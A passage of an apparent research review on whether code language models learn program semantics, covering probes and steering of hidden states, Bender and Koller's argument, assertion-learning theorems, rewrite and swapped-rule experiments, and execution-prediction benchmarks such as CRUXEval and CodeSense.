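That explanation cannot account for the result at the last layer. No attention remains after that layer, so inserting the saved hidden state must reproduce the model's original scores exactly. Yet CSD gave the right digit there for only 28.4% of these programs, even though the model had answered them all correctly. The discrepancy must come from the subtraction or the "none of these" option, so some programs may count as not ready because of how CSD adjusts the scores.

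A separate test avoids both adjustments. The researchers inserted hidden states into the prompt `# The value of x is "` and let the model choose any token. States from two to eight layers before Readiness produced the right answer in about 9% of cases, averaged over the six families, and states from the layer where Readiness began did so in about 30%. The increase supports the idea that later layers can use the state more easily from that point. Still, most "ready" states did not produce the answer in a nearly identical prompt.

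Chen and colleagues also tried to correct wrong answers. For Overprocessed programs, they took the state from the layer where the answer became ready and mixed it into the state two layers later, with a weight of 30%. This corrected 47.8% of the errors on average but also made some correct answers wrong. For arithmetic programs, it corrected 39.6% of the sampled errors, but only 60% of the Resolved programs in the comparison group kept their correct answer. For Unresolved programs, mixing the first available state into a layer near the end corrected 22–38% of errors, depending on the family, and 84–100% of the Resolved programs stayed correct.

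Attention in the late layers seems to contribute to some of the Overprocessed errors in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. In a sample of 82 errors, the wrong digit usually overtook the right one in the last six layers. Removing the part of the attention output that favoured the wrong digit corrected 13–16% of these errors, while removing a random direction corrected none. In the Llama and DeepSeek-Coder models, most of these late changes seemed to come from the feed-forward networks instead.

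The late layers also contain clues about whether a particular answer is reliable. Chen and colleagues computed a score from how strongly CSD favours one answer and how well CSD agrees with the probe. This score, which doesn't use the correct answers, separated Resolved programs from the rest with an AUROC of 0.850.

### Loops, arithmetic and function calls

The unrolled version of the `step` program performs the same updates as the loop by repeating `x, y = y, x + 1` four times. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska had found that unrolling loops disrupts models' predictions, and the outcomes suggest where the two forms differ. Answers become available at similar depths in both, but fewer become ready in the unrolled form, where 34.9% of programs are Unresolved, compared with 23.8% for loops. The difference is largest when each update changes two variables, as in `step`.

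For 107 matched pairs of such programs, the loop and unrolled runs stayed close until layer 21. After that, the loop run increasingly favoured the right answer, mostly because of its feed-forward networks. Chen and colleagues copied the feed-forward outputs of layers 25 and 26 from loop runs into the matching unrolled runs. This closed 82.6% of the gap in the right answer's score but corrected only 13 of 70 wrong answers. Copying only layer 26's output closed 59.8% of the gap when it came from the matching loop and 29.5% when it came from an unrelated program.

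This shows which layers strengthen the answer in the loop runs, but not why they don't strengthen it in the unrolled runs, because an output copied from a matching loop may simply contain the right answer.

As programs get harder, the way the model fails depends on the type of program. Increasing the number of arithmetic steps from two to four reduced the Resolved share from 42.6% to 12.6% and raised the Overprocessed share from 25.4% to 47.5%. Increasing the nesting of function calls from one level to three reduced the Resolved share from 61.1% to 2.5% and raised the Unresolved share from 19.1% to 57.4%. So arithmetic answers often become ready but are then replaced by wrong ones, while answers that depend on nested functions often never become ready.

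Value tracking remains mostly Resolved even with deeper nesting, so computing inside the functions seems harder than passing a value through them. Conditionals are the second most successful family, and most of their failures are Overprocessed. Their results vary with the type of condition, such as a numerical comparison or a list membership test. In loops, more iterations change the balance between successful and incomplete runs.

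The arithmetic result depends on how reliable Readiness is as a measure. A model that is otherwise wrong can still reach the right digit at one layer by chance, which would count as Overprocessed. When the researchers required three correct layers in a row, 74.6% of the programs that had reached Readiness still did, and a substantial Overprocessed group remained. Chance therefore explains some of the Overprocessed cases but probably not all of them.

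The code-trained Qwen2.5-Coder models generally had more Resolved programs than general Qwen2.5 models of the same size. The gains were largest on loops and function calls and smaller on conditionals. Larger code models also had fewer Unresolved programs than smaller ones.

### When the scores already contain the answer

In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) object to the common inference that if a probe is right on a model's errors, the model lost the answer between the hidden state and the output. In their counterexample, the labels 0 and 1 are equally likely, the hidden state equals the label, the score for 0 is always 0, and the score for 1 is the label minus 2. The model therefore always outputs 0, but the label can still be recovered from the score for 1.

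| Correct label | Hidden state | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Model's answer | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 |

The model is wrong whenever the label is 1, and the probe is right in all of those cases. But the model's scores still distinguish the two labels, since the score for 1 is −1 when the label is 1 and −2 when it isn't. Adding 1.5 to that score would change it to 0.5 and −0.5, and the model would always answer correctly.

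In general, if Z is the correct label, R the final hidden state, S the scores and A the model's answer, then

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | A)

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the label. In the example, these values are 0, 0 and 1 bit. All the loss occurs in the last step, when the model keeps only the highest-scoring answer. A fair test for lost information therefore compares a probe on the hidden state with a probe on the scores. Comparing the first probe with the model's answer, as many studies do, can't distinguish missing information from a simple bias towards one answer.

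Ravulapalli and Chadha ran this test on Pythia-1.4B, a general model. Each prompt assigned tasks to six entities, added unrelated words, and asked for the task of one entity. They trained one decoder on the final hidden state and another on the model's scores for the 25 possible tasks, then tested both on prompts with different wording. The hidden state gave no detectable advantage on 193 questions that the fully trained model got wrong. The two decoders' losses differed by 0.007 in favour of the scores, with a 95% interval from −0.179 to 0.162.

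The decoders were too weak for this to be conclusive. On those questions, the hidden-state decoder was right 14.0% of the time and the score decoder 18.1%, while picking one of the six tasks in the prompt at random would be right 16.7% of the time. Ravulapalli and Chadha note that they had only 20 training examples per task and tested only one new wording. Their counterexample is a stronger contribution than the experiment because it doesn't depend on the data.

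### Steering towards an answer

The same study tested whether changing hidden states could correct Pythia's errors. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained a probe to identify the correct task, then pushed the hidden state from the model's answer towards either the correct task or the probe's prediction. They compared both with a push of the same size in a random direction, at several points in the models' training. The last three columns give the number of errors each push corrected.

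| Model and training step | Errors | Towards the correct task | Towards the probe's prediction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, step 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B, step 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| Pythia-1.4B, step 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |
| Pythia-6.9B, step 143,000 | 182 | 159 | 100 | 15 |

Steering towards the probe's prediction does not require knowing the correct answer. At the end of training, steering raised Pythia-1.4B's accuracy on all questions, including those the model already got right without it, from 32.3% to 75.3%. At training step 8,000, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 25.5% to 23.8%.

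Successful steering is weak evidence that the model already held the answer, as the results at step 8,000 show. Steering towards the correct task fixed 80% of errors, but in a separate set of errors at that step, the probe identified the correct task only 23% of the time. The steering mostly supplied an answer that the probe had not found in the model. Later layers clearly respond to the steering direction, but an unmodified model may not use it.

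A probe can also become outdated as the model is trained further. Ravulapalli and Chadha tracked an Olmo 3 model through reinforcement learning on coding problems. The accuracy of a probe trained beforehand fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, while the accuracy of new probes trained along the way fell only to 79.2%. A drop in an old probe's accuracy may therefore reflect a change in how the model encodes the answer more than a loss of the answer.

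### Values that programs compute

In section 7.1 of their September 2026 text, Ravulapalli and Chadha also report an experiment in which six models track a variable's value through Python programs. When the models got the value wrong, probes recovered it 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as guessing among the prompt's candidate values would. But the probes did not do better than the model's own scores in any of the six models. The recovered value was the model's second choice in 29–41% of cases. The probes therefore provide no evidence that these models' hidden states contain information missing from their scores.

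The results were worse on real code. In four code models, probes for the final values of variables in solutions to the MBPP and HumanEval benchmarks easily beat guessing among all possible values. But they did only about as well as guessing among the values present in the program (0.9 to 1.2 times that rate). On CRUXEval-O, a benchmark that asks for a function's output, probes could identify the given input far more easily than the computed output. The models made only 7 to 12 errors on this benchmark, which is too few to show whether probes could recover the answers the models missed.

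These findings show that a probe can seem to recover a program's result while mostly recovering values from the program's text. They don't contradict the findings of Chen and colleagues, who used short programs whose answers are always single digits.

### From decodable to used

There is good evidence that correct answers can be decoded from inside models that output wrong ones, both for comparisons and sums in general models and for short generated programs in code models. The claim is not well supported for run-time values in ordinary code.

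Some evidence supports the claim that later layers can use the answer. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, hidden states become better at producing it from roughly the point that Chen and colleagues identify. The size of the gap before that point is less certain because it depends on each method's first correct prediction.

Interventions can also change a model's answers, including in code models. This does not show that the model uses the information it contains, since an intervention can supply the answer itself or push the model in a direction it would not normally take.

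None of these experiments shows that a code model normally relies on the answer a probe finds early in its layers. A direct test in the `step` program would keep the code but replace the last token's state at layer 8 with the one from `step(4, 4, 5)`, which returns 6. If the model still answered 5, it would probably be getting the answer from the code in later layers. If it answered 6, the new state would have determined the output, but that state might carry the starting values instead of the result. Using a state from an unrelated program that also returns 6 would help distinguish these possibilities.

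## Programs whose text and behaviour come apart

Some researchers doubt that predicting text can teach a model any semantics at all. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), gave a well-known version of this argument:

1. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. Form is whatever one can observe of the language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file.
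2. A language model's training data contains only form.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information for a learner to work out what it relates to.
4. Therefore, a language model does not learn meaning.

Bender and Koller treat meaning as a relation between language and something outside it, which is a speaker's communicative intent for English and a program's behaviour for Java. They treat the meaning of Java as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is a program and i is the function from its inputs to its outputs. This is close to denotational semantics, so their argument applies directly to program semantics.

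Bender and Koller illustrate this with a thought experiment. Someone trains a language model of any type, for as long as they like, on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs. The model then has to execute a program. Bender and Koller call this test ridiculous and unfair, and say that this is their point, because nothing in the training data indicates how to run a program. Adding more code of the same kind would not supply that information.

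Real code does not fit the second premise well. Programmers write tests such as `assert abs(-3) == 3` and paste results into comments and documentation. Bender and Koller accept that unit tests provide some of the missing information, but say a developer would have to equip the learner to identify and interpret them. That requirement seems too strong. A model trained to predict the next token has to predict the 3 after `==`, and it will do so more reliably if it can compute absolute values, even if nobody has told it what a test is.

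*Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned* disputes the third premise. Programmers write code for other programmers to read, so a computation often has only one natural form. A model that learns which forms are likely may therefore also learn which computations are likely. Jin and Rinard's robot model is only partial evidence against the sceptic's view because its training texts included the starting and final grids.

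### When assertions are enough

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked what a learner could get from assertions in the best possible case. Their learner can ask an oracle whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and the oracle always answers correctly:

oracle(e, e′ | context) = 1 if e and e′ have the same value in that context, otherwise 0

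After asking the oracle a finite number of questions, the learner must turn each expression into a representation. Another program, which cannot consult the oracle, then receives two representations and a context, and decides whether the expressions are equal in that context. The learner succeeds only if these decisions are always right for every language in a given class, since it is not told in advance which one it is learning.

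Merrill and colleagues prove that assertions are enough if a language is **strongly transparent**, meaning that each expression has the same value in every context where it is valid. Arithmetic on plain numerals has this property, because `2+6` is 8 wherever it appears. The learner can go through all possible strings in a fixed order, use assertions to check whether each one equals `2+6`, and stop at the first match, which is `8`. It then represents `2+6` by the position of `8` in the list. The search for `4+4` stops at the same position, so the other program can determine that the two expressions are equal. The search always ends, because it eventually reaches the original expression, which equals itself.

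Variables break this condition. In the running example, `a > b` is true for the inputs 7 and 3 and false for 3 and 7. To show that assertions can then fail, Merrill and colleagues construct a class of languages with programs like this one:

```
def leq():
    return n < M
print(leq())
```

Each program contains an ordinary number in place of `n`. `M` is a constant of the language. The learner does not know its value, which may be infinite, and has to determine when `leq()` equals `True`.

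Suppose the learner asks about n = 5, n = 80 and n = 1,000, and the oracle returns "equal" each time. `M` could be infinite or 1,001. Both values fit these answers, but the program with n = 1,001 behaves differently in the two cases. The same problem arises after any finite number of questions, so no learner succeeds on the whole class.

Merrill and colleagues conclude that assertions do not provide enough information to fully emulate a language's semantics. This is true of the class they construct, but we can infer little about Python from it because Python has no such hidden constant. Context-dependent values alone do not cause the failure, because a learner that knows `M` can succeed even though the value of `leq()` still changes with `n`.

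The proof also relies on `n` having no upper limit. If `n` can be at most a million, about 20 well-chosen questions are enough to find `M` or show that it is above the limit. A model that learns from a fixed set of files cannot choose its questions, so it might need many more examples. The definition of success also allows no errors, but a model could make some errors and still understand most programs. The theorems therefore don't settle how much semantics a code model learns in practice.

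### Changing the text

If a model's answers depend on what a program does, they should stay the same when someone rewrites the program without changing its behaviour, and change when someone alters the rules of the language but leaves the program's text unchanged. A model that relies on how code looks could fail either test.

Troshin and Chirkova claim that code models may miss semantic equivalence, based on solutions to a single programming problem. The problem is to check whether every character in a string has an equal neighbour, which is true of `aabbb` but not of `aab`. They collected 550 Python solutions that the competition site had accepted and 384 that it had rejected, then trained linear probes to separate the two groups. The probes did only slightly better than a classifier that counts the tokens in each program. The text model BERT did about as well as the code models, although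 it was worse on nearly all the paper's other tasks.

This is weak evidence that the models can't recognize equivalent programs. The accepted solutions all behave alike, but the rejected ones can fail in many different ways, and the probe never compares two programs. The probe's input is the average of all the token vectors, so a detail that makes a solution wrong may have little effect on it. With only 934 programs, a probe might also fail to learn a distinction that the hidden states contain.

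*Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned* tested models by hiding the comparison operator in a Java condition and having the model fill it in, rather than by using probes. The task is similar to one used to train CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. The test was repeated after one of two rewrites. A block swap exchanges the branches of an `if` statement, so `==` has to become `!=`, and `<` has to become `>=`. An operand swap turns `a > b` into `b < a`. The baseline was RoBERTa, a text model. The figures are percentages of correct operators, and the last column counts only the cases where the model was right both before and after the rewrite.

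| Rewrite | Model | Original | Rewritten | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block swap | RoBERTa | 48.1 | 29.0 | 1.9 |
| Block swap | CodeBERT | 84.6 | 63.7 | 59.0 |
| Block swap | GraphCodeBERT | 88.0 | 68.3 | 65.2 |
| Operand swap | RoBERTa | 52.6 | 13.0 | 10.4 |
| Operand swap | CodeBERT | 93.5 | 88.0 | 86.8 |
| Operand swap | GraphCodeBERT | 95.3 | 92.1 | 90.7 |

The last column is the most informative for block swaps. A block swap always changes the correct operator, so a model that gives the same operator each time can't be right on both versions. RoBERTa is almost never right on both, which suggests that it mostly ignores the order of the branches. GraphCodeBERT is right on both in about two thirds of cases. Operand swaps are a weaker test, partly because `a == b` and `b == a` have the same operator.

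In 55% of the block swaps, neither version of the condition appeared in GraphCodeBERT's training data. The model still got both versions right in 53% of these swaps, so it was not simply repeating conditions from that data. When both versions did appear there, it got both right 85% of the time. Giving the variables uninformative names such as `var1` hardly changed the overall result (64.6% instead of 65.2%), but moving the condition into a separate Boolean variable before the `if` lowered it to 52.5%.

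Accuracy fell sharply when the original operator was `<` or `>`, because the models often confused strict comparisons with ones that include equality. For example, they might answer `>` where `>=` was correct. These two operators give different results only when the operands are equal, so a model that confuses them still has the direction of the comparison right. The researchers suspect that the models made these errors because `>=` and `<=` are rare in the original conditions.

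They also compared the vectors that the models produce for whole programs. Each program had two altered versions, both with the branches swapped. One also had its operator changed to match, so it behaved like the original. The other kept the old operator, which made its text more similar to the original but changed its behaviour. On average, the equivalent program's vector was closer to the original's, by about 16% in GraphCodeBERT and 28% in CodeBERT. This is consistent with the vectors encoding behaviour. But the program with the old operator also pairs a condition with the wrong branch, which is unusual in real code, and the vectors may partly reflect how unusual it is.

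The researchers conclude that the models learn a robust representation of computational semantics. Their results support the narrower conclusion that the models have learned which conditions go with which branches, and can still match them after some rewriting of the code. Programmers write both `if (x == null)` and `if (x != null)`, ordering the branches to match, so the training data probably includes many examples of each arrangement. The task also never requires a model to work out a value.

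Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's rewrites are a harder test because the models had to predict outputs. Renaming variables often changed those predictions but had little effect in the operator experiment. One likely reason is that the hidden operator depends mostly on nearby code. With only the next 50 tokens as context, GraphCodeBERT still got both versions of a block swap right 54.6% of the time. Predicting an output, however, can require carrying several values through the whole program.

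Loop unrolling, the rewrite that disrupted their models most, leaves every computed value the same and removes the need to keep checking the loop's condition, so the only added difficulty for a system that executes each line in turn should be the longer text.

The share of predictions that change after a rewrite can be misleading by itself. A model may change its answer even when it receives the same program twice, so the rate of such changes is a useful baseline. A model that always answers 0 never changes its prediction, so researchers also need to report accuracy.

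### Changing the rules

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, kept programs the same and changed what their symbols meant. They used C*, a small version of C with integers, conditionals and loops. The prompt contained a program and a full set of formal rules for running it, and the model had to predict the final value of every variable.

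In one version, the rules follow Plotkin's style and describe execution in very small steps. The rule for adding two numbers is

⟨v₁ + v₂, σ⟩ → v₃, where v₃ = v₁ + v₂

The first plus sign is a symbol in the program, and the second stands for actual addition. To change the meaning of the symbol, Thimmaiah and colleagues changed the condition to v₃ = v₁ − v₂. Their swapped rules exchange addition with subtraction, multiplication with division, "less than" with "greater than", "equal" with "not equal", and "and" with "or". For the running example, these rules give different results:

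| Inputs for `a` and `b` | `c` under ordinary rules | `c` under swapped rules |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 3, 7 | 0 | 10 |
| 7, 0 | 0 | 7 |

When `a` is 3 and `b` is 7, `a > b` now means that 3 is less than 7, which is true. Since `and` now means "or", the whole condition is true and the first branch runs. There, `a - b` adds the numbers and gives 10. A model that applies the ordinary rules would output 0.

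A third set of rules keeps the ordinary operations but writes them with symbols from the Caucasian Albanian script, which rarely appears in text. These symbols have no familiar meaning that could conflict with the rules.

Thimmaiah and colleagues tested eleven models, mostly general-purpose ones. They first checked that the models could read the notation by having them match rules with English descriptions, and most models scored close to 100%. The table below gives the percentage of 162 short programs whose final state a model predicted correctly using the small-step rules.

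| Model | No rules given | Ordinary rules | Swapped rules | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, answering directly | 32 | 25 | 5 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning in steps | 75 | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, answering directly | 50 | 33 | 4 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, reasoning in steps | 81 | 69 | 3 | 33 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
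| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 99 | 98 | 100 |

The last four models were trained to reason before they answer. For Llama and Qwen, writing out the steps greatly improved accuracy under ordinary rules but did not help under swapped ones. The reasoning probably made them better at carrying out the operations they already associated with the symbols. It also improved their scores with unfamiliar symbols, so they could follow new rules to some extent when the old meanings didn't interfere.

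Thimmaiah and colleagues also wrote the rules in K, a framework that describes execution in larger steps. With these rules, QwQ scored 71% on the swapped language, compared with 7% with the small-step rules. The programs and the swapped meanings were the same, so the gap must have come from the form of the rules rather than from familiar meanings. However, o3-mini did worse with K (41% instead of 63%).

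Swapped rules and unfamiliar symbols hardly reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on short programs, but they reduced it much more on long ones. On randomly generated programs with a median of 794 lines, it scored 69% under ordinary rules, 39% under swapped rules and 47% with unfamiliar symbols. GPT-5-mini fell from 55% under ordinary rules to 17% under swapped rules and 23% with unfamiliar symbols. Both models were less able to keep applying new rules as programs required more work.

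Thimmaiah and colleagues infer that models often rely on associations from training instead of the rules they receive. Their results support this well for most of the models they tested, but this does not imply that those models lack program semantics. A model that had learned C perfectly, and always applied it, would also fail on the swapped rules, because it would still treat `+` as addition when told that it now means subtraction. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether a model can adopt new semantics than of whether it has learned the usual ones.

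Ordinary programming sometimes requires the same ability. In Python, a programmer can define a class whose objects subtract when code adds them, so that `X(10) + X(3)` produces an object holding 7. A model has to use the class definition to predict this result, since treating `+` as ordinary addition would give 13.

### Predicting what programs do

Execution prediction on ordinary programs comes closest to Bender and Koller's thought experiment. Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) built *CRUXEval*, a widely used benchmark for this task, from 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. They had Code Llama 34B write about 102,000 functions that use common operations on strings, lists and dictionaries, removed those with heavy arithmetic, random behaviour or long running times, and sampled the 800 from the rest. A good programmer should be able to solve each problem in about a minute without taking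 notes.

One task gives the model a function and an input, and the model predicts the output. The other gives it an output, and the model has to find an input that produces it. One of the functions looks like this:

```
def f(string):
    string_x = string.rstrip("a")
    string = string_x.rstrip("e")
    return string
```

The first line of the body removes all trailing `a`s from the string, and the next removes all trailing `e`s. For `"xxxxaaee"`, the first line does nothing because the string ends in `e`, so the result is `"xxxxaa"`. GPT-4 answered `"xxxx"`, as if the order of the lines did not matter.

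In 2024, GPT-4 predicted 63% of the outputs correctly when answering directly and 81% when reasoning in steps. The best open models reached 44%. Models that were better at writing code were not always better at predicting its results. WizardCoder 34B, a version of Code Llama trained further on text from GPT models, solved 73.2% of the problems on the code-writing benchmark HumanEval, compared with 53.7% for Code Llama, but it showed no comparable improvement on *CRUXEval*.

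Those scores are now mainly of historical interest. In Thimmaiah and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted the final state of every short program with no rules in the prompt, and GPT-5 also predicted outputs well in Gao and colleagues' tests. At least for short programs, models can therefore do what Bender and Koller thought impossible for a system trained on form alone.

This success doesn't show which of their premises is wrong. The models' training data may include many tests and recorded outputs, and developers also train recent models to do more than predict existing text. To isolate the effect of form, researchers would have to remove every assertion, test and recorded result from a collection of code, train a model on the rest, and test whether it can predict outputs. If it could, form alone would have been enough. If it couldn't, a control model trained on the same amount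 of unfiltered code would show whether the missing results were responsible.

Real software is much harder to predict than short, self-contained functions. Roy, Chen and colleagues (*CodeSense*, 2025) ran the tests of 744 projects in Python, C and Java and recorded the values at each statement. From these records they made more than 4,000 questions, which they used to test 14 models, including the code models Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. Most of the models were small, and the larger ones, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, so the scores do not describe the best current models.

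No model correctly predicted the results of more than half of the single Python statements. On blocks of three statements, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was right about 20% of the time for Python and less than 10% of the time for C. Arithmetic and library calls were the hardest to predict, while comparisons and constant assignments were easier. Some failures may be due more to missing information than to a poor grasp of semantics, since a call to Python's `os` library, for example, can return something that depends on the computer running it.

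The models also predicted the number of times a loop runs more accurately than the values its variables hold afterwards, probably because the program's text can contain the number of iterations, as in `range(100)`. Roy and colleagues let the models answer with approximate categories instead of exact values. Defining the categories did not help on its own, but accuracy improved when the prompt included three worked examples. Like the results with swapped rules, this suggests that many models have trouble applying a definition they have just received.

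One way to improve execution prediction is to train models on execution traces, which record the program state as each line runs. Thimmaiah and colleagues mention Meta's Code World Model (2025), an open model for research on code generation, as an example. Jiang and colleagues' training on final variable values is related. Bender and Koller's argument does not apply to such models, because the training data pairs programs with their behaviour, and Bender and Koller exempt systems whose training data specifies semantic relations. Traces are still text, though, so if such a model succeeded, it would mean that text can supply the missing relation if it contains the right information.

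Even a very high score on execution prediction leaves some doubt about how a model gets its answers. Benchmark functions are short, and in CRUXEval a language model wrote them, so they may resemble code that other models have seen many times. A published benchmark can also end up in later training data. Bender and Koller expected that memorized responses might earn high scores on tests that don't demand perfection. Testing a model on rewritten functions, or on new ones of the same difficulty, would show whether it depends on familiar code.

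A correct output also doesn't show that a model followed the program's execution. Thimmaiah and colleagues had models trace short programs, writing out every rule and every intermediate state. Under ordinary small-step rules, o3-mini predicted all the final states correctly but only 5% of the traces. GPT-5-mini predicted 100% of the final states and 17% of the traces, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99% and 32%. The models may have reached many of the final states by skipping some of the steps, which would be enough to capture what a program computes but not how it runs.

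The low trace scores could also come from occasional mistakes, because a single error makes the whole trace wrong and the median program in this set takes 20 steps. Scoring each step separately and checking whether the final state is still correct after a mistake in the trace would help show whether the model's answer depends on the steps it writes.
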